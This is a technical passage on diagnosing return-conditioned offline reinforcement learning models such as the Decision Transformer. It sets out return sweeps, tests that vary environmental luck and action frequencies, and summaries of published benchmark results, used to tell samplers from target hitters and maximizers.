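Before interpreting the network, Bloom checked its calibration (how closely its returns matched the requested ones) to find out whether it could imitate episodes of varying quality or was simply a good player. At a target of −1 it reliably failed, at 0 it mostly survived without reaching the green square, and near 1 it reliably succeeded. Between these targets, the match was poor. A target of 0.3 produced a return closer to 0.8, which Bloom attributed to returns around 0.8 being far more common in the training data.

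The results at −1 and 0 are evidence against a return maximizer, which would have gone for the green square every time, but they don't rule out a target hitter. Bloom judged the calibration good enough to proceed, but it covered only average returns. A comparison with a count-based sampler would also have tested the individual choices, and might have shown whether the miss at 0.3 came from the data or from the network.

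The input encoding caused another problem. Bloom had represented objects by code numbers, with 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so an obstacle's input value was three quarters of the goal's. Early versions of the network avoided the goal along with the obstacles. Bloom fixed this by showing the network the final step of each episode more often, a change that a count-based sampler would have to copy. The codes also made the network avoid walls especially strongly. It apparently never hit one even at a target of −1, when doing so would have met the target. Someone who didn't know about the codes could easily mistake this for a preference.

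*Decision Transformer Interpretability 2.0* uses a larger model, MemoryDT, with three layers, a width of 256 and a memory of nine steps. The model must look at a key or a ball, then walk down a corridor and turn toward the matching object. Bloom generated 24,000 episodes with a trained agent, a third at a temperature of 1 and the rest at 5, so that the data would include mistakes and recoveries. MemoryDT learned to succeed or fail on request, but not to adjust its speed to the requested return.

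Bloom could steer MemoryDT by keyboard while reading its action probabilities. With a target of about 0.9 and one particular arrangement of the objects, these probabilities did not clearly favor either turn at the end of the corridor. Under greedy decoding, MemoryDT turned around, looked at the first object again, and then went to the correct one. With a target of 0, it turned toward the wrong object 88 percent of the time, so it seems to have already had the information it needed. The greedy run on its own looks like a deliberate check, but the look back might also be a habit of the agent that supplied the data. Counting how often that agent looked back would help settle the question.

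## Sweeping the requested return

The simplest test is to request a range of returns, from far below the average in the training data to above the maximum, run many episodes at each, and plot the achieved return against the requested one. Bloom's calibration check on the gridworld model was a small sweep of this kind.

The plot should show individual episodes as well as averages. A model that scores 0 in half its episodes and 100 in the other half averages 50, so on a plot of averages it seems to hit a target of 50. It also helps to mark the axis with the lowest and highest returns in the data and the lowest and highest the task allows.

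### The curves to expect

In a made-up deterministic task, an agent walks past ten coins and can pick up or leave each one. The return is the number of coins it picks up. The recorded players picked up each coin half the time, so their average return was five. About one recorded episode in a thousand has a return of ten, and about as many have a return of zero.

In this task, if the agent still needs *g* coins and *n* are left, the sampler picks up the next one with probability *g* ÷ *n*. When asked for two coins, it takes the first one 20 percent of the time. The probability drops to zero once it has two and rises to one if it needs every remaining coin, so it always finishes with exactly two.

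| Coins requested | Sampler | Target hitter | Return maximizer | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 on average |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 on average |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 on average |
| 12 | No prediction | No prediction, or 10 if it aims for the nearest return | 10 | 5 on average |

On the plot, the sampler and the target hitter follow the diagonal, where achieved and requested returns are equal. The maximizer's line is flat at the top. Behavior cloning isn't given the target, so its line is also flat, but at the level of the data.

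Low targets are the most informative because the policies' returns differ most there. Asked for 2 coins, a policy may collect 2, 10 or about 5, depending on its type, but every type except cloning collects 10 when asked for 10. Researchers usually evaluate return-conditioned models by requesting a very high return, so most published scores come from the least informative part of the curve.

Low targets are useful only if the data contain low returns. Where examples are scarce, the return a real network achieves differs from the one requested, and adding data reduces this error slowly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on the error whose data-dependent term is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data.

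Targets above the maximum give ambiguous results. No recorded episode has 12 coins, so the sampler's formula gives no prediction, but a network will still output something. If it has learned the *g* ÷ *n* pattern, a request for 12 coins with ten left implies a probability of 1.2, which the network would probably treat as certainty and take every coin, as a maximizer would. Another network trained on the same records could behave erratically.

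A diagonal plot, where achieved return equals requested return, can't show whether a model is sampling actions in proportion to how often they led to that return in the training data or choosing actions to hit the target. Distinguishing the two requires a task with random outcomes or a change in how often each action appears in the training data.

### What published sweeps found

Most sweeps use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded episodes from simulated robots and other tasks. Its robots include HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. The "medium" data come from one policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. The "medium-replay" data contain everything an agent recorded while learning to reach that level, and the "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert episodes. Scores usually run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

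In the original sweep, reported in *Decision Transformer*, achieved and requested returns were highly correlated on all eight tasks. They matched almost perfectly on HalfCheetah, Walker (a two-legged robot) and the video game Pong. The robot tasks used medium-replay data.

Later sweeps gave less favorable results. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) spaced seven targets evenly between the bottom 5 percent and the top 5 percent of the returns in each data set. They trained three networks per method and ran 100 episodes per target on the robot tasks and ten on Atari games. They rescaled the returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. On this scale, a model that got the same return at every target would have an average error of at least 28.6.

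The Decision Transformer's average error was 7.2 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, so it clearly responded to the target there. On the medium data its error was 36.9, no better than if its return had stayed the same for every target. Tanaka and colleagues' model feeds the target into the network through separate pathways so that the other inputs can't obscure it. This reduced the error by 44.6 percent on the robot tasks overall and by 65.5 percent on Atari. On HalfCheetah's medium data, however, the error fell only to 36.3, because the returns in those data are so close together that the network has little to learn from.

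Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran a finer sweep, requesting returns at intervals of 100 reward points from the benchmark's minimum to its maximum, with 30 episodes at each target. They found that models hardly responded to the target on HalfCheetah. Their error measure is the root-mean-square gap between achieved and requested scores over all targets. On HalfCheetah's medium data, five earlier models had errors between 25 and 29. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 50 would have an error of 28.9.

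The two groups seem to disagree about HalfCheetah's medium-replay data:

| Model | Error in Tanaka and colleagues' sweep | Error in Yang and Zhang's sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 1.8 | 50.2 |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the range of targets, although the error measures also differ. Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns well inside the range of the data. Yang and Zhang requested returns up to the benchmark's maximum, although the best policies trained on these data by imitation score only about 40. A model that hit every target up to 40 and scored 40 at all higher ones would have an error of 26.8 over the whole range, while a model that scored 40 at every target would have an error of 30.6. The measure therefore barely separates two completely different policies. The Return-Aligned model's error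 of 50.2 is too large for either pattern, which suggests that its returns collapsed when the target went beyond the data.

It would be better to report the error separately for requested returns below the data's average, between the average and the maximum, and above the maximum. Only the error below the average gives much evidence about whether a model is maximizing.

### When a flat line means that the model ignores the target

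A flat line more often means that the model ignores the target than that it always goes for the highest return.

The height of the line helps to tell these apart. A maximizer's line is near the best return that the task allows, while a model that ignores the target should score about as well as behavior cloning. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, report both scores for the standard data sets, with the Decision Transformer conditioned on a high return:

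| Data set | Behavior cloning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 36.6 | 84.3 |

The target must affect the model's score on Hopper, because the model scores more than twice as much with it as without it. The HalfCheetah scores provide no evidence that it matters there. If the HalfCheetah score stayed at about 40 for every requested return, that would fit a model that ignores the target, and it would be far below the expert score that a maximizer might reach.

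Experimenters should run the cloning control themselves. *Decision Transformer* reports a cloning score of 4.3 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, compared with 40.2 in Pei and colleagues' table. Using the lower score as the control would make the target seem to matter enormously. The two networks and training procedures probably differed.

EpiCare, a medical simulation, gives a clearer case of an ignored target. Pei and colleagues trained models on simulated clinicians' treatment records and requested 40 percent and then 80 percent of the highest return in the data. The Decision Transformer hardly responded to the change, and its results at both targets were close to those of behavior cloning.

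Cloning only the successful episodes is another useful control, since it approximates a sampler conditioned on success. *Decision Transformer* reports this comparison on a task in which an agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. The training data came from random actions. With 1,000 episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 percent of the time and the filtered clone 69.9 percent. With 10,000 episodes, the rates were 94.6 and 95.1 percent. Ordinary cloning stayed below 2 percent, so the target clearly mattered, but its effect was about the same as that of copying only the successful episodes.

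The experimenter can also add low-return episodes to the training data and repeat the sweep. In the coin task, adding many episodes in which players took only one coin would pull the cloning line down from 5, but a maximizer would still take all ten. If a model's flat line drops along with the cloning line, the model was following the data. This control is impossible with data like HalfCheetah's medium set, where nearly every episode has a similar return and the two lines are close together from the start.

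### Looking inside for the target's influence

Tanaka and colleagues examined the first attention layer of a Decision Transformer trained on medium-replay data from Ant, a four-legged robot. Nearly all the attention went to the states and very little to the returns-to-go. During episodes, the return-to-go fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero at every target they plotted, so the model kept collecting rewards at the same rate after reaching its target.

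A maximizer would also overshoot low targets like this, so the comparison with the Return-Aligned model is more informative. That model learned to predict the same recorded actions from the same data, but its design forces it to use the returns. Its average error on these data was 3.5, against 23.2 for the Decision Transformer. If this design change is enough to make achieved returns match requested ones, the Decision Transformer's flat curve probably came from its architecture and not from a learned preference for high returns.

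Low attention to the returns is only weak evidence that a model isn't using its target. Wang and colleagues showed that only the latest return-to-go should matter, so a network that used the target perfectly could still give almost no attention to the older ones. A more direct test is to hold the state and history fixed, change the latest return-to-go, and measure how much the action probabilities change. If they don't change in any state, the model isn't using the target. If they do change but the achieved returns stay flat, the flat returns have another cause.

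The history could be one such cause, since past steps can reveal which policy produced them. *Decision Transformer* reports much better Atari scores with 30 or 50 past steps as input than with one. In a sweep, a few good early moves might lead the network to continue like an expert even with a low target. The experimenter can check for this by reading the action probabilities at the first step, before there is any history.

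### Models built to maximize or to hit the target

A test for maximizing should give a positive result on a model built to maximize. Yang and Zhang's sweep includes two such models, QT and QCS, which both add a learned value function to a return-conditioned transformer. During training, the value function's gradients push the transformer's predicted actions toward higher estimated value. Yang and Zhang remark that such methods often push a model toward the highest-value actions regardless of the target return.

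Across nine robot data sets, QT and QCS averaged about 90 points at high targets, while the Decision Transformer averaged 76. But their errors between requested and achieved returns over the whole sweep were larger, at 34.2 and 32.8 against 21.4. On Walker's medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7. A flat line at QT's best score there, 112.6, would give an error of about 69 for targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, so QT's curve must have been nearly flat and close to its best score. The Decision Transformer's error on the same data was 18.9, so the data contained enough variety for a model to respond to the target. The most likely reason QT didn't is that its value function pushed it toward high returns.

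If a model of unknown type produces high returns at low targets, and another model has learned to produce low returns from the same data, this suggests that the first model is optimizing. It may still produce its favored action without comparing alternatives.

Pei and colleagues' model, Doctor, can serve as a known example of target hitting because its designers built in an explicit search. At each step, it varies the requested return slightly to generate candidate actions, estimates the value of each, and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the actual target. Removing the search while keeping the same network raised the average error on HalfCheetah's medium data from 16.2 to 26.2, and on Walker's from 12.0 to 28.6. Considering more candidates also brought the returns closer to the target.

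Doctor still missed some low targets. In a small maze where the agent earns more the closer it is to a goal, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. A return of 10 over 300 steps would require staying about 3.4 units from the goal throughout, which may be impossible in this maze. The left end of the curve flattens even though Doctor searches for actions whose value matches the target. An experimenter who hadn't worked out the lowest possible return could mistake this flattening for a tendency to avoid low returns.

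Yang and Zhang's own model, Q-Align DT, also uses a value function, but uses it during training to penalize the network whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower target to an action with a higher one. The average error fell to 9.0. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data it fell to 1.2, which is surprisingly low for data from two policies of very different skill.

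A model could hit an intermediate target by running like the expert for a while and then slowing down. To check whether Q-Align DT did this, Yang and Zhang plotted the robot's speed during episodes and found that the model adjusted its gait and speed to the target. They then tested it on a new task, holding a specified speed, with only the target return to control it. It scored −142, where 0 would be perfect, while other return-conditioned models trained on the same data scored between −755 and −1,299. Q-Align DT could therefore produce speeds between those in its two sources of training data. This goes beyond replaying whole episodes, but a network that blends smoothly between slow and fast running would manage it without planning. The training also rewarded an orderly response to the target, so the match between requested and achieved return is weak evidence about what the network computes.

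### Above the data's maximum

How models behave when the requested return exceeds the data's maximum has been a puzzle since 2022. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a plain network that receives only the current state and the average reward to earn per remaining step. On low-quality data, RvS's return followed the target up to about the data's maximum and then collapsed, while the Decision Transformer's curves leveled off for targets above the maximum. When both were trained on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and given an expert's return as the target, RvS scored −0.4 and the Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

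Nguyen and colleagues traced the plateau to the model ignoring the target, although doing well when the request is impossible could look like a sign of maximizing. The Decision Transformer takes the state and the return-to-go as separate inputs, so its attention layers can ignore a return unlike any in training. When the researchers joined the two into a single input, which the network can't ignore, the model followed the target closely within the data and deteriorated quickly above the maximum, like RvS.

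They also found a way to give RvS a plateau. During training, they raised the return labels of the best episodes above the data's maximum and left the actions unchanged, so the network simply learned to predict the same actions for impossible returns as for very good ones. RvS then scored 40.4 on the task where it had collapsed.

Models that aim for the target add to the ambiguity because the same model can follow the diagonal at ordinary targets and behave like a maximizer at extreme ones. If every available return is below the target, the closest one is also the highest, so Doctor's rule selects the action with the highest estimated value. When the target is below the maximum, the same rule can select a worse action because its estimated value is closer to the target. Yang and Zhang prove a similar result for an idealized version of Q-Align DT, assuming that the data cover every action.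 When the target exceeds every recorded return, the data contain no examples to imitate. The only remaining requirement is that the action be at least as good as those chosen for lower targets, which leaves the highest-value action.

A target above the data's maximum is more useful if the task allows it. Pei and colleagues created such targets by removing the best episodes from Hopper and Walker data before training. Doctor's achieved returns kept matching the requested ones for some distance past the new maximum, while the Decision Transformer's did not reliably do so. *Decision Transformer* had reported some success of this kind on the video game Seaquest. An exact sampler has no records to copy at these targets, so success shows that the model generalizes, but not that it plans. In the coin task, a network trained on episodes with at most seven coins could collect nine just by extending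 the *g* ÷ *n* pattern.

### Raising the target when outcomes involve luck

When returns depend partly on luck, the sampler's curve can leave the diagonal and even turn downward. This can affect sweeps in games like 2048, or Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent. Russo explains the effect with an imaginary row of 100 slot machines, or "arms", each paying between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and rarely pays much more or less. The other 99 average 0.5, but mostly pay either very little or nearly 1. The behavior policy pulls all the arms equally often. The sampler imitates the pulls that paid more than some threshold, which Russo varies.

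The figures below are for the case where all 99 volatile arms have the middle shape in Russo's range. The behavior policy pulls the special arm 1 percent of the time and earns 0.504 on average.

| Threshold | Special arm exceeds it | A volatile arm exceeds it | Sampler pulls the special arm | Sampler's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost always | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
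| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 helps because it excludes many payoffs from the volatile arms and few from the special one. At 0.99, the special arm rarely qualifies because its payoffs cluster around 0.9. Most qualifying pulls are then lucky ones from volatile arms, so the sampler favors those arms and earns less than the behavior policy did. The turning point is a threshold of about 0.97, which the special arm is no more likely to exceed than a typical volatile arm.

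Russo derives a formula for this trade-off. It gives the ratio of the estimated improvement from a threshold to the improvement from Russo's labels that preserve the original goal. This ratio equals how much more sharply the threshold separates the arms, multiplied by the correlation between an arm's advantage in passing the threshold and its advantage in average payoff. A higher threshold can separate the arms more sharply while reducing the correlation, and once the correlation becomes negative, so does the threshold's estimated improvement.

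A return maximizer pulls the special arm at every threshold and averages 0.9. A planner that maximizes the chance of passing the threshold also pulls the special arm at 0.8, but at 0.99 it pulls only a volatile arm, and its average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The sampler's average rises by less than 0.01 and then falls by about as much. With only 30 pulls per target, noise would hide the sampler's rise and fall, but the second planner's drop would be obvious.

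## Varying how much luck the environment contains

In Russo's slot machine example, a very high threshold led the sampler to favor machines that were occasionally lucky. Experimenters can use this effect as a test by keeping the requested return fixed and varying the environment's randomness. As randomness increases, a sampler's choices should get worse by a predictable amount, while a return maximizer should keep taking the action with the best average return.

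*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme version of the earlier choice between a sure payoff and a gamble. The safe action always earns 10, and the risky one earns 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. A sampler asked for 100 always takes the risky action and earns 1 on average. The training data also include the failed attempts, but their return label is 0, so they don't affect what the model does when asked for 100.

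The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions, rewards and next states. Selecting episodes with a high return shifts all three, but a model controls only the actions. Russo writes that imitation copies the actions of successful episodes but cannot recreate their luck.

### Raising the luck in steps

In a made-up task, a steady action always returns 1 and a gamble returns 0 on average. The behavior policy chooses each action half the time, and the user requests a return of 1. At the lowest level of luck, the gamble always returns 0. At higher levels, the gamble has a greater probability of returning 1, and the experimenter makes the losses larger to keep the average at 0.

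| Chance that the gamble wins 1 | Loss otherwise | How often the sampler gambles | Sampler's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 | 47% | 0.53 |

A return maximizer never gambles, and neither does a target hitter, because the steady action is always the surest way to get 1. Behavior cloning gambles half the time at every level of luck. To tell the maximizer from the target hitter, the experimenter can add a version in which only the gamble can produce the requested return, like the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a small chance of 1.

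The averages have to stay fixed because a planner would have good reason to choose differently if they changed. At every level of luck, the experimenter also has to collect new episodes, train new networks and new controls, and check the probability each network gives to the gamble against the value in the table.

Detecting rare losses takes a lot of data. At the highest level, if the records contain only ten gambles, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them lost. The gamble then looks exactly as good as the steady action, and even a perfect planner working from these records would have no reason to prefer either. With 100 recorded gambles, the chance that none lost is about one in 38,000.

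### Randomness added only at test time

Some experiments train a model in a predictable environment and add randomness afterward. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared the Decision Transformer with behavior cloning and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based learner that deliberately gives low estimates to actions outside its data. CQL did best when randomness was high and data quality was low. But the original tasks were all deterministic, and Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) point out in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* that randomness was added only at evaluation, after training on deterministic data.

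Adding randomness only at test time measures adaptation. The training episodes contain no wins that depended on the added randomness, so a sampler has none to copy. In the made-up task, neither a sampler nor a planner trained at the lowest level of luck would gamble, and raising the luck at test time would not change their choices. In longer tasks, the added randomness takes the model into states that its training data may not cover. A sampler can do badly there, and so can a planner that still plans by the old rules.

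### The gambling task

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the standard demonstration of the problem. The agent chooses once between a sure reward of 1 and two slot machines. One machine gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. The other never gives exactly 1, so requesting a return of 1 rules it out.

Suppose the data contain 100 episodes of each action. All 100 sure choices and 50 plays of the first machine returned 1. Two thirds of these 150 episodes are sure choices and one third are plays of the machine, so a sampler conditioned on a return of 1 earns ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5), or about −0.17, on average. Both kinds of planner take the sure reward every time and earn 1.

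The sampler improved on its data, even though its average was negative when a sure gain was available. The recorded choices averaged −0.75 even without the second machine. Russo's theorem predicts this kind of improvement. The share of episodes that return 1 rises from 50 percent in the data to 83 percent for the sampler.

The sampler loses money here because it moves only part of the way from the recorded behavior toward the best action, a failure that Russo calls over-conservatism. The loss doesn't come from a conflict between getting the requested return and earning more on average. If we leave out the second machine, 1 and −6 are the only possible returns, so the two goals are the same, and the sampler still loses money.

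Greedy decoding hides the whole effect, because the sampler gives the sure reward a probability of two thirds. A greedy model therefore always takes it and earns 1, as an optimizer would. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would take the sure reward 80 percent of the time and average 0.3.

Adding more luck doesn't solve the problem with greedy decoding. When the behavior policy takes every action equally often, a greedy sampler chooses the action most likely to produce the requested return. In a one-step task, a target hitter chooses the same action, so the two agree at every level of luck. The experimenter can separate them only by changing how often each action appears in the data.

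### Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues also tested longer games. In Connect Four, the opponent usually played optimally but on rare occasions failed to play in the rightmost column, so some of the recorded wins depended on this mistake. A return-conditioned model asked for a win sometimes played as if the opponent would repeat the mistake, which it usually didn't.

The paper's results table lists a score of 0.8 for the return-conditioned transformer in this experiment, but its text gives 0.2. An appendix reports 0.24 for a plain network, so the figure in the text probably refers to that network. The difference matters when quoting the score, because 0.8 would be a modest weakness and 0.2 a severe one.

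The other game was a short version of 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. The player wins, for a return of 1, by making a 128 tile. The records mixed expert play with random play, and some of the wins came more from luck than from skill. The return-conditioned model could not distinguish these from skilled wins. CQL scored higher than the return-conditioned model, although Helson and colleagues' summary of the earlier work reverses their order. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, did better than either.

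Paster and colleagues trained models on between 5 and 100 percent of a data set of five million frames. ESPER improved with more data, but the return-conditioned model didn't. One would expect this lack of improvement from a sampler, because extra episodes only make its estimate of the recorded frequencies more exact, and those frequencies include the lucky wins. A planner that learns how the game works from its records should benefit from more of them. The return-conditioned model's failure to improve could have other causes, such as a network that is too small, but ESPER's improvement rules out the possibility that the additional data contained nothing useful.

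Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, reran the 2048 experiment with five training runs per method. The Decision Transformer again settled on a policy that was clearly below the best, as did a model that cloned the top 10 percent of episodes. This similarity is consistent with copying, because selecting the best episodes also selects the luckiest. On simulated robots with noise added to their movements, however, the filtered clone's scores dropped sharply as training went on, while the Decision Transformer's held up better. This may be because a return-conditioned model also learns from the episodes that the filter discards.

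Both groups measured how well the models played, not how closely their moves matched a sampler's. In a game as large as 2048, nobody can compute the sampler's probabilities by counting, because most positions occur only once. The models fail in the direction expected from copying, but a poor planner might also fail in a game that is hard to predict.

### Slipping on FrozenLake

FrozenLake allows closer comparisons. In this small grid world, an agent crosses ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Yang and colleagues' version, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability *p* and otherwise slips to one side. They varied *p*, using the same value to collect each model's training data and to test the model.

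The researchers also varied the quality of the data. They started with an agent trained at *p* = ⅓, where it reached the goal about 70 percent of the time, and replaced 30, 50 or 70 percent of its choices with random ones. Each data set had only 100 episodes. They compared the Decision Transformer with behavior cloning and with their own method, Dichotomy of Control, and averaged the results over five seeds.

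With 30 percent random actions, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control, and both did better when the ice was less slippery. At 50 percent, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipping. At 70 percent, the Decision Transformer did little better than behavior cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy.

A sampler should behave much like this. If the recorded player is good, most successful episodes contain good moves, and copying them works even on slippery ice. If the player mostly moves at random, many successes contain a bad move that a lucky slip corrected. The bad move is then labeled a success, and the sampler ends up close to plain cloning, as it did with Russo's two nearly equal slot machines.

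A model that ignored its target would also score close to cloning, so the average scores can't distinguish these explanations. The sweep also doesn't hold expected payoffs fixed. Changing *p* changes the chance of reaching the goal by every route and may change which route is best, so even a perfect planner would score lower on slippery ice. In addition, the recorded agent was trained for only one value of *p*. The grid is small enough that an experimenter could address these problems by computing the best policy and the exact sampler at each value of *p* and checking which one a network's action probabilities follow.

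### A replication in a phone network

The experiments from 2022 used games and toy problems. Helson and colleagues used newer data from a simulated mobile-phone network, in which five users move among three base stations. At each step, the agent can raise, lower or keep the signal strength each station requires to accept a user. The reward depends on the users' data rates. Half of the 1,000 training episodes came from an expert policy and half from a mediocre one.

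The researchers retrained every method at each level of randomness. They first let the users move only within small areas, then let them roam, and finally added fading, random changes in signal strength caused by obstacles and reflections. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Alongside the Decision Transformer and CQL, they tested the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer, whose training also favors actions with a high predicted average return.

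| Method | Limited movement | Free movement | Free movement and fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 95.1 | 81.5 | 47.7 |
| Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | 95.6 | 83.0 | 80.4 |
| CQL | 94.6 | 84.8 | 94.0 |

The methods scored almost the same under random movement alone. CQL's lead of 3.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty, because each score comes from 30 test episodes with a standard deviation of about 50. The 46-point gap under fading is almost three times its standard error. These comparisons account only for variation between episodes, not between training runs.

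Fading is also the closer match to the test described above, because it changes only the rewards, not the users' movements or the signal strengths that the agent sees. It doesn't hold average rewards exactly fixed, since a user's data rate rises more slowly than the signal strength, but CQL's high score suggests that an agent could still learn a good policy from the data. The Decision Transformer's score dropped, as a sampler's would if luck had given mediocre episodes high returns, because requesting a high return would then no longer pick out the expert's actions. A cloning control would have shown whether 47.7 is about what an agent scores by copying the whole mixture.

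Helson and colleagues also removed some of the data, with free movement and no fading. When they removed half of the expert episodes, the Decision Transformer's score fell from 81.5 to 59.9, while CQL's fell only from 84.8 to 81.4. When they removed half of the mediocre episodes as well, the Decision Transformer scored 73.2, so it seemed to do better with even less data when the expert's share was back to its original level. A sampler depends on this share, because with fewer expert episodes, a larger proportion of the high returns in the data comes from lucky mediocre ones. But each score came from only 30 test episodes, so the difference between 59.9 and 73.2 could easily be chance.

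The effect was milder in a smaller experiment with a simulated moon lander. Adding wind in both training and testing lowered the Decision Transformer's score from 90.4 to 83.5 and CQL's from 101.2 to 96.9, while the Critic-Guided version stayed at about 92. The lander and phone network results both suggest that moderate randomness does limited harm to a return-conditioned model when much of its data comes from an expert.

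### Taking the luck out of the request

Several groups have repaired return-conditioned models by changing the number or label that the models receive. A model repaired this way can pass the test without planning.

ESPER, from Paster and colleagues, sorts the training episodes into clusters and labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. It uses an adversarial loss, which penalizes one network when another succeeds, to make the state changes within each cluster as random as in the real environment. In the gambling task, this prevents ESPER from putting a machine's wins in one cluster and its losses in another. Plays of the losing machine get a label of −2.5 whether they won or lost, and only the sure reward gets a label of 1. A model that copies the episodes labeled 1 therefore always takes the sure reward.

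Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't handle randomness in the rewards themselves. They also point out that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, and a model conditioned on that average would mix them.

Dichotomy of Control replaces the return with a learned code that summarizes what happens later in the episode. The code may contain information about the later actions, but a constraint on mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) keeps out anything about rewards or next states that the history and the current action don't already reveal. Selecting episodes by their code therefore changes the probabilities of the actions but not those of the rewards or next states. Yang and colleagues prove that if the model is perfectly trained and the data reflect the real environment, the average return predicted for a code is the one the model will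 get.

To choose a code, the program draws many candidates, estimates the average return of each with a learned value function, and gives the network the one with the highest estimate. In the example with rewards of 10 and 100, a code can record that the agent took the risky action but not that it won. The risky code gets an estimate of 1 and the safe code an estimate of 10, so the program picks the safe one. The designers wrote this search, and it runs outside the network that chooses the actions. That network still copies the recorded actions that go with its code.

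Gao and colleagues' model, ACT, uses another label, the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the average choice in the same state. A separate value function estimates this by averaging over chance events. On 2048, averaging the luck out of the labels and then asking for the best ones was enough for ACT to learn to make the 128 tile every time. The labels required no search for an optimal policy, because the value function in that experiment estimated only how well the recorded players would do.

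So experimenters need to know which labels a model was trained on before they interpret a pass. If they don't know, requesting a low return can still distinguish some of the repaired models from return maximizers. According to Paster and colleagues, ESPER can achieve any possible average return in the gambling task. If asked for −2.5, it should play the losing machine, while a return maximizer would still take the sure reward.

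## Changing how often the training data take each action

Adding luck to a one-step task can't distinguish a greedy sampler from a target hitter if the recorded players took every action equally often. Unequal frequencies can, because only the sampler's choices depend on them. An experimenter can therefore keep the payoffs and the requested return fixed, change only how often the players take each action, and train new models. The sampler's choices should shift with the frequencies, while the target hitter's should stay the same, provided the data include each action often enough.

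The formula also predicts how far the sampler's choices will shift. With two actions, its odds of choosing A over B equal the players' odds multiplied by how many times likelier the requested return is after A than after B. That multiplier is constant, so doubling the players' odds doubles the sampler's. On a log-log plot of the model's odds against the players' odds, a sampler produces a line with a slope of 1. A network that has learned to plan, but still gives both actions some probability, should produce a flat line. The sampler's slope also depends on temperature, rising to 2 at a temperature of 0.5.

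### Making the better action rare

Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a Bernoulli bandit, a one-step choice between two slot-machine arms that pay 1 or nothing. The better arm pays with probability 1 − *p*, but the behavior policy pulls it with probability *p*. The worse arm pays with probability *p* and gets the other pulls. At *p* = 0.1, this is the earlier task in which the sampler chose each action half the time. The sampler splits its choices evenly at every *p*, because wins on each arm make up *p* × (1 − *p*) of all pulls.

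The researchers used 1,000 recorded pulls for each value of *p*, from 0.1 to 0.5. Return conditioning and cloning only the winning pulls both split evenly between the arms at every value. The researchers' own method, Dichotomy of Control, always came close to the best possible average. All the models were tables, so the experiment confirms the formula but doesn't show what a neural network would do. Dichotomy of Control also succeeds because a separate value function ranks its codes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still falls short at stitching, so passing this test doesn't mean that a model can plan over several steps.

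This bandit changes the payoffs along with the habits, and the two changes cancel out. It is more informative to fix the payoff probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 and change only the better arm's share of the recorded pulls:

| Better arm's share of the data | Players' average | How often the sampler pulls it | Sampler's average | Greedy sampler's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 8% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
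| 5% | 0.14 | 32% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 69% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of planner always pull the better arm and average 0.9. When the better arm accounts for 5 percent of the pulls in the training data, wins on it make up 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of the data and wins on the worse arm make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the sampler chooses the better arm only 32 percent of the time.

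Greedy decoding makes this worse, because the sampler's most probable choice is now the worse arm. A greedy sampler always pulls that arm and earns 0.10, less than the players did. Russo's proof that a sampler asked for success does at least as well as its data doesn't cover greedy decoding. When the better arm's share exceeds 10 percent, the greedy sampler always pulls the better arm, and its choices match a planner's. Experimenters who can only observe greedy choices should therefore test shares above and below the point where the sampler's most probable choice switches.

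### Cautious optimizers

Some optimizers, such as CQL and TD3+BC, also avoid rare actions, CQL because its value estimates are low by design and TD3+BC because of its cloning term. If one of them neglects the rare arm, it may look like a sampler.

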